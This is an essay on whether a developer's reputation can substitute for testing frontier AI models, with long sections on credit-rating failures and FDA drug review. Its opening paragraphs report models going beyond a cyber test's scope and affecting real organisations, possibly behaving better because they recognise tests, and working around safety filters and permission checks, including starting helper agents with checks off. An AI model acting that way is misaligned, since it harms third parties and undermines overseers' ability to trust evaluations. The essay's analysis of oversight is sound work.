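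Experts can disagree about what a good test result means, even after a serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models' results are much weaker evidence of safety, because a test is less likely to detect unsafe behavior in models that recognize it.

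Outside evaluators also work under tight limits. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, half the period the Code suggests. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Much of this nominally independent evidence depends on the developer's honesty, although these conditions don't make the findings wrong.

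Other problems arise because the model's surroundings change after the test. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the standing instructions used on the company's own website, which remind it about safety, than without them. A business that builds a product on a model may leave such instructions out. Some teams in the Mythos 5.2 biology exercise also had trouble with the software around the model, and a later update could remove those obstacles. The Code tells testers to account for tools a company is planning or considering, but they can't account for tools nobody has thought of yet.

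Staff may also use a model long before the public can. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that its engineers used the new model for large software migrations before release. The Code requires a full assessment before a company puts a model on the market, but lighter, automated tests can be enough during development. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any harm the model causes while staff are already using it.

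Internal use produces evidence that tests cannot. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting helper agents with those checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. By the rule of three, testers would need at least 30,000 comparable responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

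### What one good test costs

Answering some questions about a model takes people, laboratories and months of work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models with their safety filters turned off. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, so their time alone came to about 22,600 hours, or roughly eleven years of full-time work.

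In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

These results are a useful corrective to written tests, on which models of the same generation could outperform experts. But even a trial this large was inconclusive. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group to succeed, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants may also have underused the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

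The trial's evidence was already becoming outdated before the trial ended. GPT-5 became available to participants with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026 and warned against using them as an estimate of the worst case. By September, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The 2025 trial can't confirm or refute that judgment, and repeating it for every release would take longer than the gap between releases.

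### Where evidence about the developer helps

Evidence about a developer's past conduct is most useful when testers have to rely on information the developer supplies. An evaluator with ten days and a set of company benchmark scores needs to know whether the company's earlier figures were accurate and complete. A developer that reports its own mistakes earns some trust, but it can still overlook others, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and disclosed three. It found a fourth only while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside review, and then widened the search to 481 million.

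Outside reviewers can do little if they see only the company's own argument. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers expect later reviews to have different terms.

Assessing security and internal use requires evidence about the company's present practices. For security, an evaluator can check that the company keeps a register of every copy of the model's weights and regularly reviews who can reach them, both of which the Code requires. For internal use, the evaluator can ask who approved the model, what the monitoring covered and whether anyone repeated the tests after adding a new tool. The company's past conduct is also relevant if it has promised such checks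 before and then skipped them.

Evidence about the developer can't reveal abilities that nobody has discovered. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. METR also relied on earlier models when it couldn't find an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. It concluded from their trend, and a little extra information from Anthropic, that the model was probably an ordinary step forward. That reasoning fails if a model departs from the trend, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's biology tests would give warning of such a jump. Even an honest developer can report a new ability only after someone has found it by testing the model or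 watching it in use.

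## Credit ratings: what happened when rules relied on the raters' reputation

An evaluator who trusts a developer's reports assumes that the developer would lose more from being caught in a false report than it could gain by writing one. An evaluator who trusts an outside checker makes the same assumption about the checker. For decades, US financial regulators relied in this way on the reputations of credit rating agencies, private firms that judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The results give some idea of when the fear of losing its reputation keeps an organization careful, and of how well that fear works when the product is new.

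### What a rating means and who pays for it

Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business, with 98% of all outstanding ratings from agencies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognized, according to Hunt (2009), *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*. S&P and Fitch grade debt from AAA, the safest, to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Debt rated BBB- or higher is "investment grade." In a 2010 statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Carl Levin put the historical expected loss at less than 0.05% for AAA investments and less than 1% for BBB investments.

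The rating agencies describe a rating mainly as a ranking, in which AAA debt should default less often than A debt, and they do not assign a fixed probability of default to any grade. But they say a grade means roughly the same thing for every kind of debt. S&P, for example, expected A-rated bank bonds and A-rated commercial mortgage securities to default at broadly similar rates over the long run.

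Investors can see most ratings for free. The issuer, the company or bank selling the debt, usually requests the rating and pays for it.

An agency may rate a company or a single security. The rating of an ordinary corporate bond depends largely on the company that issued it, whose accounts analysts can study and whose managers can cut costs or raise money in a crisis. A mortgage-backed security depends on a fixed pool of home loans held by a separate legal entity. If the borrowers stop paying, investors usually can't recover their losses from the bank that sold the loans, however good its record is. The agency therefore has to judge the security itself, much as an evaluator might have to judge a model apart from its developer.

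Banks divide such a pool into layers, and losses hit the bottom layer first. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) gives the example of a $1 billion pool in which the top $850 million is rated AAA. The lower layers absorb the first $150 million of losses, so AAA investors have a 15% cushion. A smaller cushion lets the bank sell more AAA debt, on which it pays the least interest. Before the financial crisis, agencies gave AAA ratings to 80% to 95% of a typical deal backed by subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit, or by slightly less risky "Alt-A" loans.

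### How private opinions became legal requirements

John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909, and the government first wrote ratings into a formal rule in 1931. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, traces what followed. Under the 1931 rule, national banks could value bonds rated BBB or higher at the price they had paid, but had to write down lower-rated ones. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised these banks, barred them from buying speculative bonds and referred them to the rating manuals to identify such bonds. More than half of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds did not qualify. The Missouri Bankers Association protested that this reliance on private agencies was "wholly unwarranted by their records in the past."

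In 1973 the SEC went further and let brokers hold less capital against highly rated securities if the ratings came from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations." It did not define the term, and in practice the label protected the established agencies from newcomers. Hundreds of later rules on banks, pensions, insurance and money market funds also relied on credit ratings.

Partnoy argues that these rules changed what the agencies were selling, and illustrates this with an imaginary meat inspector. At first, shoppers pay for the inspector's seal because it has proved accurate, so a few bad certificates would ruin the business. Then the government bans the sale of meat without a seal from an approved inspector. Sellers now need the seal whether or not shoppers trust it, and the inspector can certify poor meat as long as the government doesn't withdraw its approval. Partnoy calls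 such a seal a "regulatory license". On this view, a good credit rating was valuable mainly because it let issuers and investors do things that the rules would otherwise have forbidden or made expensive.

### When reputation keeps a rater careful

The case for trusting a rater's reputation comes down to one condition. A rater that cares only about profit will stay careful as long as

gain from carelessness < chance of exposure × future profit lost if exposed

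Suppose an agency could gain $4 million by hiring fewer analysts and giving clients the grades they want. There is a 10% chance that investors will find out, in which case the agency loses future business worth $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million, which is more than the gain, so the agency stays careful.

Any one of three changes can reverse this result. If a new product makes lenient ratings worth $15 million, the gain exceeds the expected loss. If a boom hides bad ratings and the chance of exposure drops to 3%, the expected loss falls to $3 million. It also falls to $3 million if the law requires clients to keep buying ratings, so that exposure costs the agency only $30 million. These figures are invented, but all three changes happened in the mortgage market.

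*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models a credit rating agency whose reputation keeps it honest only if it earns a large enough share of its income from sources other than complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. It can build trust with accurate ratings and later profit from that trust by selling inflated ones. An agency's record may therefore be a poor guide to its future conduct when that record is at its best.

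According to Hunt, Moody's rating revenue from structured finance, the business of turning pools of loans into securities, rose from $172 million in 1999 to $891 million in 2007. In 2006, structured finance provided 54% of the company's rating revenue.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) added rating shopping, in which an issuer shows a deal to several agencies, sees what rating each proposes and pays only for the ones it chooses to publish. Shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 10% chance of mistakenly rating a bad security AAA. An issuer that consults all three has a 27% chance of getting at least one AAA, and investors never see the other ratings.

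In Bolton and colleagues' model, a single agency can serve investors better than two competing ones, because a second agency gives issuers another chance to find a good grade. They cite evidence that the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as competition from Fitch increased. They also found that agencies have more reason to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors take ratings at face value and failures are less likely. The same is true in their model for clients who bring an agency a lot of business. In one SEC sample, twelve banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of subprime mortgage deals.

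Hunt argues that reputation would fail on new products even without shopping, conflicts of interest or legal requirements, because an agency has no reputation to lose for rating something it has never rated before. In Hunt's example, a good rating of a new product is worth $1,000 to an investor, and a bad one costs the investor $500 by steering money into poor investments. If investors think there is a 75% chance that the agency can rate the product well, they will value its rating at $625. An agency that knows it can't still gains by selling the rating, since refusing would earn it nothing. Investors are also sensible to buy such ratings, because they are worth buying on average.

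### Enron and the mortgage securities

Raters can also fail on an ordinary company, as they did with Enron, an American energy company. On November 8, 2001, Enron disclosed that it had overstated its earnings by more than half a billion dollars since 1997. Moody's and S&P kept it at investment grade until November 28, four days before it went bankrupt, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rating the Raters*. By then its shares had fallen to just over a dollar, from $8.41 at the close on the day of the disclosure.

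The agencies replied that Enron had deceived them. The Los Angeles Times' *Rating Firms Say Enron Misled Them* reported that a Moody's director told senators that material information had been missing. S&P accused Enron of "multiple acts of deceit" and, according to Insurance Times, pointed to studies showing that its ratings had a very good track record. S&P's record on other companies may well have been good, but it could not reveal what Enron was hiding.

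The mortgage failures were far larger. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a US Senate subcommittee, cites S&P's own figures, which show that only 0.04% of the home-mortgage securities S&P had originally rated AAA had defaulted by September 15, 2007. On a single day four months later, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of other debts. Many CDOs were backed by lower layers of mortgage deals, and the agencies used the existing ratings of those layers to set the size of the CDO's cushion, so an error in a layer's rating carried over into the CDO's rating.

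By 2010 Moody's and S&P had downgraded the vast majority of their AAA mortgage securities to junk (below investment grade). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

### Whether trust in bond ratings carried over

One explanation for the disaster is that agencies had earned investors' trust by rating corporate bonds, and investors extended that trust to products with little history. The default records fit this explanation. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund compared these records in the Review of Finance in 2017, using Moody's data from 1980 to 2010. The table shows how much debt with the same A grade defaulted. The accuracy ratio measures how well all of the grades ranked debts by default risk, and random grades would score zero.

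| Type of debt | A-rated debt that defaulted | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal bonds (sample) | 0% | 0.44 |
| Government bonds | 0% | 0.36 |
| Corporate bonds | 0.51% | 0.40 |
| Bonds of financial companies | 4.13% | 0.30 |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 |

A-rated structured finance products defaulted about 53 times as often as A-rated corporate bonds. Issuers sold many of these products just before the crash, which accounts for some of the gap. Cornaggia and colleagues found that structured products still did worse after controlling for issue date and features such as size and maturity.

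Banks had sold layered mortgage securities since the 1980s. The subprime versions became important only after 2000, and they had little history outside a period of rising house prices. The 0.04% default rate was accurate, but it came mostly from years when a borrower in trouble could sell the house or refinance.

It is harder to establish why investors trusted the ratings. Hunt notes that Moody's and S&P, the leading bond raters, also gained strong positions in rating the new products, as one would expect if their reputation carried over. Rating the new products on the same scale as bonds was crucial to selling them. But some investors may have cared only that the law recognized a AAA rating, and others, such as pension managers whose pay hardly depended on results, had little reason to check it.

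There is better evidence that the damage to the agencies' reputation did not spread to their bond ratings. In the second quarter of 2008, Moody's revenue from structured finance was 56% lower than a year earlier, while its revenue from rating investment-grade US bonds rose. Official inquiries criticized the structured finance ratings but largely did not criticize the corporate ones. The agencies' established reputation helped them sell ratings of the new product, but they lost little of their older business when those ratings failed. If the same holds for AI, a developer's reputation for safe chatbots could lead to lighter scrutiny of its autonomous agents, while a failure with agents would do little harm to its chatbot business.

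These records also help separate the explanations. Issuers generally paid for corporate bond ratings too, and the law also relied on those ratings, so neither fact alone can explain the failure. Cornaggia and colleagues found that ratings were most generous for the kinds of debt that earned the agencies the most at the time, which supports Mathis and colleagues. Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* defends reputation as a safeguard and puts more of the blame on regulators' reliance on ratings. But pressure from regulated investors should have inflated ratings for all kinds of debt, and municipal bonds did better than their grades implied.

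### The agencies' defense

The agencies blamed a collapse in house prices that almost nobody had foreseen. S&P's president wrote that its assumptions drew on data going back to the Great Depression. Moody's told the Senate that it had warned repeatedly about careless lending and had raised its loss estimates and cushions for pools of subprime mortgages by about 30% between 2003 and 2006.

Ashcraft and colleagues tested this defense on 3,144 mortgage deals containing 12.1 million loans, nearly 90% of all such deals from 2001 to 2007. They found support for part of it. Deals with larger cushions tended to contain worse loans, so the ratings were informative. Standards also did not decline steadily over the whole period, since cushions grew between 2001 and 2004 even after adjusting for risk.

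From early 2005 to mid-2007, however, the loans became much riskier while the cushions stayed about the same size. Deals with many loans to borrowers who had not documented their income did worse every year than their ratings implied, including in years that the crisis barely touched. Investors could have seen this in public data before the crisis began. The fall in house prices explains much of the size of the losses, but it can't explain why the agencies treated some plainly riskier deals too leniently years earlier.

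### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required every federal agency to review its rules and replace references to credit ratings with another standard of creditworthiness. Partnoy had called for much the same change eleven years earlier. He wanted regulators to use credit spreads, the extra interest investors demand for holding a riskier bond, because market prices change faster than ratings.

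Section 939A does not bind state insurance regulators or private investors, many of whom write ratings into their contracts and investment policies. It also left issuers free to choose and pay their raters. The Senate voted in May 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to structured deals, but the final act ordered the SEC to study the problem first. In 2019 and 2020 the SEC was still holding meetings about other ways to pay raters, according to *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel, 2020), a defense of the existing system.

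Greater concern for reputation did not clearly improve credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the act and found that the later ones were lower, gave more false warnings and were less informative when they changed. They concluded that the agencies were protecting themselves from blame. The act also exposed the agencies to more lawsuits, so the study can't isolate the effect of section 939A. But it suggests that an AI verifier worried about its reputation might reject safe models as well as dangerous ones.

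S&P Global reported that defaults among its structured ratings fell to a 15-year low in 2022. This is encouraging, but S&P also had an excellent record in September 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis.

### Licensed verifiers for AI

Several recent proposals would give private firms a similar role in AI. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments know too little about frontier models to write good rules, because companies build them in secret and even the builders don't fully understand them. She proposes a "regulatory market," in which the government would decide what level of safety it wants and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. These regulators would compete to find better ways of checking AI, and the government would hold them accountable for the results.

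*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer that meets a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up with the technology and wants the government to authorize several bodies so they can try different approaches. He also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

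*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers article that the Institute for Law & AI republished in 2026, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. It raises this objection to the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and to a Connecticut pilot program for up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help developers in court.

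The mortgage market supports this objection. There are so few frontier developers that losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income. Competition between verifiers would help the public if they competed to find dangers, but developers who choose their own verifier may prefer one that finds fewer. Legal protection would also make a certificate valuable whether or not it was accurate, as in Partnoy's meat example. Ball's plan to license many verifiers would reduce their market power, but it would also give developers more verifiers to choose from.

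Hadfield would have the government revoke the licenses of verifiers with poor results. This works for common harms that appear quickly, such as fraud. But a verifier's clean record would prove as little about the risk of rare catastrophes as a developer's does. The government could judge verifiers sooner by retesting a sample of the models they pass. It could also use Hadfield's proposed confidential register of frontier models, where developers would have to disclose their tests and any dangers they know about.

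Some remedies proposed for credit ratings would also work for AI safety assurance. Mathis and colleagues advocate a "platform-pays" model, in which a central body chooses the rater. This would stop AI developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. Bolton and colleagues would make issuers pay before they see the result and would publish every rating, so that an issuer could not hide a bad one. They warn that a rater sure of its fee has less reason to invest in good methods, so they also want someone to oversee the methods. Hunt would make agencies give up their profits from low-quality ratings of new products, unless they had disclosed the low quality in advance. That rule would give an AI verifier a reason to admit that it doesn't know how to test a new model. The AI audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would need similar protections. Groups that publish scorecards on AI companies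 without being hired avoid the conflict of interest, but they usually have access to less information.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. Partnoy's article describes an encouraging precedent, Underwriters Laboratories, which several insurance companies founded in 1901 to test appliances for hazards. It earned trust before the law gave its label any special status. When a grateful manufacturer gave four of the laboratory's engineers expensive watches, they reported the gift, and the laboratory's president made the manufacturer take the watches back.

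But insurers need to know what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist, and that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. An insurer covering a frontier developer would have the same trouble setting a premium for a model with new abilities, and would need someone to test the model first.

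## How a drug company's history affects the review of its next drug

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) results from trials of that drug, however well its earlier drugs turned out. Companies have needed the agency's approval since 1938, and since 1962 they have had to show that a drug is effective as well as safe. The agency also considers whether the company can manufacture the drug properly, but its 1991 staff guide, *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities*, describes the data in the application as the main basis for approval.

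Researchers who measured review times have found that some companies get faster decisions than others, although no rule rewards a company for a good record.

### Faster decisions for familiar companies

Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, studied drug applications from 1990 to 1992. After allowing for differences between the drugs, she found that the FDA was faster to review applications from companies that spent heavily on research and concentrated on fewer lines of business. Companies with more employees and more applications also had shorter reviews. Olson argues that reviewers treat such traits as signs of a good company or application, which makes them less worried about approving a dangerous or useless drug.

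Olson's sample contained only approved drugs. A small company that waited for years and never got an answer would not appear in it, so the sample could understate how much better large companies did. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) therefore also included drugs that the FDA had not approved. It used review times for 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000, with data on the company's history for 538. Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the companies with the highest sales, compared with 15% of those from small companies. Including the unapproved drugs more than tripled the estimated effect of a company's size.

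The researchers then counted how many new drugs each company had previously submitted. Companies with six more past submissions had reviews about three months shorter on average. A company with 30 submissions could expect a decision 15 to 18 months sooner than a company with one, a large difference given that the average successful review took about two years. Past submissions explained 30% to 55% of large companies' advantage, depending on how the researchers treated mergers.

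A company's prestige seems to matter too. *Arbiter of science* (2012) examined 839 applications that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004 and found faster approval for companies with higher standing in science. Standing in fields unrelated to the drug had a stronger effect than standing in the drug's own field. A reviewer who used prestige only as evidence about the drug should have given more weight to standing in the drug's own field, since a company's reputation in heart disease reveals little about its new cancer drug. The effect of prestige also grew after a major drug withdrawal in the industry, when reviewers had most reason to examine the drug itself closely.

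These advantages can change with the rules. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews, and the agency now has target times for its decisions. In Carpenter and colleagues' data, the effect of past submissions fell by half after 1992. They cite later work by Olson, who found that the advantage for certain firms had disappeared and suggested that the new incentives gave reviewers less reason to rely on such signals. However, the prestige study covers twelve years after the change, so informal credit probably didn't vanish altogether.

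### How a neutral regulator can favor a company it knows

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed mathematically that a company can get faster approvals without making safer drugs or having too much influence over the regulator. The regulator in his model has no favorites and no special dislike of risk. It wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe, and it has to decide when to stop reviewing a drug and approve it. Waiting brings more evidence, but patients and companies complain about the delay. Approval is final in the sense that recalling a dangerous drug would not restore the regulator's reputation.

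The regulator starts with a belief about how dangerous new drugs are, with average *m* and variance *s*. During the review it watches harm build up in trials. After time *t* it has seen total harm *x*, and *σ*² measures how noisy the trials are. Bayes' theorem then gives:

estimated danger = (*m*/*s* + *x*/*σ*²) / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²)

remaining uncertainty *S* = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²)

As in the actuaries' credibility formula, the trial results get more weight as they build up, and the uncertainty shrinks.

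Carpenter's regulator approves a drug only when its estimated danger is lower than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would require, because more evidence might prevent an irreversible mistake. Under the ordinary comparison, the regulator would approve the drug as soon as its estimated danger fell below the benefit of approval. Waiting is worth more when *S* is large, so a drug must look very safe to win approval early in a review. The standard relaxes toward the ordinary comparison as the regulator learns more.

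Carpenter then supposes that each company adds a fixed amount to the danger of all its drugs, low for a careful company and high for a careless one. The regulator can't see this amount but can estimate it from the company's earlier submissions. The more submissions it has seen, the less uncertain it is about the company, and therefore about the company's next drug, so it gains less by waiting and approves sooner. This happens even if the regulator has learned only that the company is average.

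It can also happen when the company is somewhat worse than average. Suppose a regulator will accept a drug that seriously harms at most 10 patients in 10,000, and requires its estimate plus the uncertainty to stay within that limit. It estimates that a newcomer's drug harms 8 in 10,000, give or take 3, and that a drug from a familiar company with a mediocre record harms 9, give or take 1. The familiar company's drug just passes, because 9 plus 1 is 10. The newcomer's drug appears safer but fails, because 8 plus 3 is 11. If the estimate stays at 8, the regulator needs more than twice as much evidence to approve it. Someone who looked only at approval times would conclude that the familiar company makes safer drugs.

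In the full model, the familiar company wins if

excess danger ≤ (1 + *st*/*σ*²) × (*S*² for the newcomer − *S*² for the familiar company)

The excess danger is how much worse than average the familiar company's drugs seem to be. The right-hand side shrinks as the review goes on, because trial results replace what the regulator knew about either company. Familiarity therefore helps a company most when approval is quick, and it can't make up for a terrible reputation.

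In the proof, trial results move both estimates at the same speed, but a regulator that knows little about a company should give more weight to the trials. Excellent results would then help a newcomer more than the formula allows and narrow the gap.

Even so, the model suggests that an evaluator should ask what a faster decision leaves out, because Carpenter's regulator saves time by collecting less evidence about the drug, not by moving the company up the queue. He also notes that companies would have a reason to flood the regulator with frivolous applications if applying were cheap. Drug development costs too much for that, but a small update to an AI model is cheap enough that a developer could become familiar to an evaluator through a series of harmless releases before submitting a dangerous one.

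### Capture, information or familiarity

Carpenter and colleagues found little sign that companies with more political influence get faster approvals, as they should if large companies owed their advantage to capture. Economists have often explained the advantage this way, meaning that an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it to keep competitors out. But foreign companies, which can't contribute directly to American election campaigns, got decisions about two months sooner than domestic ones, and old companies waited longer than young ones. Spending on lobbying seemed to help in some comparisons, but the effect disappeared in almost all of them once the researchers accounted for past submissions.

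This is reasonable evidence against capture at the review stage, though it has gaps. The researchers had lobbying figures only from 1997 onward and applied them to the whole period. They also could not observe influence at earlier stages, when the FDA directs the pace of trials and companies decide whether to apply.

Pressure from patients explains another part of the pattern. Patients press harder for the first treatment for their disease than for the fifth. Zucker (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, analyzed 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and found that the FDA approved the first drugs for a disease faster than later ones. Differences between diseases explained this pattern better than differences between companies did. Large companies can more easily afford to be first, so they benefit from the preference for early drugs even though it isn't based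 on which company makes them.

Separating information from familiarity is much harder. In Olson's account, reviewers favor certain companies because those companies tend to make better drugs, while in Carpenter's, they favor companies they know well, including some that make slightly worse drugs. Under both accounts, frequent applicants should get shorter reviews, since a company that makes good drugs will probably survive to submit more of them. Carpenter acknowledges that a decisive test would need data on the drugs' actual quality. His study with colleagues lacked such data, so its figures for "familiarity" may partly reflect the quality of the drugs.

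### Whether the credit was deserved

The FDA hired the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton (2008) to find out why some applications succeed in the first round of review and others need several. The consultants examined 185 applications for new drugs and biological products from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. Half of the applications succeeded in the first round.

| Applicant's experience | Approved in the first round |
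|---|---|
| No earlier approval | 38% |
| Any earlier approval | 55% |
| Earlier approval, but in a different field | 45% |
| Earlier approval in the same field | 58% |

In this study, experience in the relevant field helped most, as one would expect if companies learn how to test a particular kind of drug. The result may differ from that of the prestige study because the two studies measured different things. Relevant experience helps a company write an application that passes, while general prestige may make reviewers comfortable deciding quickly.

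Experienced companies had learned, among other things, how to deal with the FDA. Of the companies with no earlier approval, 52% did not meet with the agency before the final large trials, compared with 28% of experienced ones. FDA staff told the consultants that newcomers' unfamiliarity with the process led to poor applications. The FDA and the companies probably learned about each other, though Carpenter and colleagues had argued that only the FDA was learning, partly because merged companies, which already knew the agency well, still gained from a longer history.

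Large companies also succeeded in the first round more often than small ones, 58% of the time versus 41%. Nearly all of the gap came from priority applications, which the FDA aims to decide in six months and where the rates were 78% and 48%. For standard applications, which have a ten-month target, the rates were 38% and 35%. If large companies had the advantage because they made better drugs, the gap should appear in both groups. Booz Allen Hamilton suspects that small companies struggle to answer the agency's questions in time.

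These studies measured how the FDA treated applications, not how the drugs later affected patients, so they can't show whether experienced companies' drugs were safer or whether those companies deserved the credit they received. The consultants did not assess the applications' scientific merit, and they measured success by the FDA's own decisions. If reviewers favored companies they knew, the approval rates would also reflect that favor. A better test would compare withdrawals and new safety warnings after approval for drugs from experienced and inexperienced companies.

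An evaluator could safely have skipped little of the review, even for experienced applicants. Companies with an earlier approval in the same field still failed the first round 42% of the time. Almost all of the 92 failed applications in the sample had a major problem with safety, effectiveness or manufacturing. An agency that trusted experienced applicants without a full review would have approved many drugs before anyone fixed those problems.

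### The formal penalty for dishonesty

The FDA has an official penalty for a dishonest record but no official reward for a good one. The penalty grew out of a scandal among makers of generic drugs, who can win approval without repeating the full trials if they show that their copy matches an existing drug. Some companies cheated by having the brand-name product tested in place of their own. Swit (2017) names two such "switches," involving Dyazide and Maxzide, as origins of the policy.

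A congressional subcommittee began investigating in July 1988. By July 1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal payments from generic drug companies and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. According to the lawyer Gibbs (2005), companies offered the payments in return for favorable treatment. This was a crude form of capture, and it would not have shown up in the statistical studies because Carpenter and colleagues excluded generic drugs.

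In September 1991 the FDA published what it now calls the Application Integrity Policy. To apply it, the agency usually needs to find a pattern or practice of wrongful conduct that raises serious doubt about a company's data. Bribery and fraud count, as do repeated careless errors in important material. The FDA's procedures for staff, *Application Integrity Policy*, define a pattern as more than one instance, while a single act can amount to a practice. The agency doesn't have to prove intent or wait for a criminal conviction.

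Once the FDA invokes the policy, its reviewers stop scientific work on one, several or all of the company's applications so the agency can first check whether the data are real. The FDA can also withdraw existing approvals that rest on fraudulent data. A company that wants to replace such data normally has to submit a new application, which a senior executive must certify as accurate.

To return to normal review, the company must hire an outside consultant to look for every wrongful act, and the FDA must receive the consultant's reports when the company does. The company must also remove the people involved from any authority over regulated work, withdraw questionable applications and carry out a written plan to prevent a repeat. FDA inspectors then check that it has done so. The agency restores normal review for all of the affected applications together, so a company can't fix only the application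 for its most profitable product.

There are exceptions for drugs that patients badly need, including breakthroughs and products with only one supplier. The exceptions protect patients, but they also make the penalty weakest for the companies that are hardest to replace. A government that depended on one developer's AI models would have the same difficulty penalizing that developer.

Drug companies objected that stopping all of a company's reviews amounted to a ban, that the FDA had no legal power to impose one, and that it should stop only the applications directly affected by the fraud. In FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), the agency replied that the policy delays a decision without ruling out approval. It also had evidence for suspecting a company's other applications. Every company that had made illegal payments to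 FDA staff had also submitted fraudulent applications, and in most cases where the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it found them in others from the same company.

Congress created debarment, a power to ban people and companies, in the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992. Debarment depends on criminal convictions, and the U.S. Code lists felonies such as bribery, fraud, perjury and false statements among the grounds for debarring an individual. It therefore comes only after a court case, while the Application Integrity Policy lets the FDA act as soon as it has good reason to distrust the data.

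### Ranbaxy

This process can take a long time, as it did for Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic drugs. In September 2008 the FDA placed Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib under an import alert. On February 25, 2009, the FDA announced that the factory had falsified data and test results in approved and pending applications, and that the agency was halting its review of applications from there (FDA 2009).

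At that point the FDA had no evidence that Ranbaxy drugs on the market failed their quality specifications and had not identified any health risks from them, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Takes Regulatory Action against Ranbaxy India Plant* (2009). The FDA acted on the company's conduct, even though an evaluator who considered only known harm to patients would have found a clean record.

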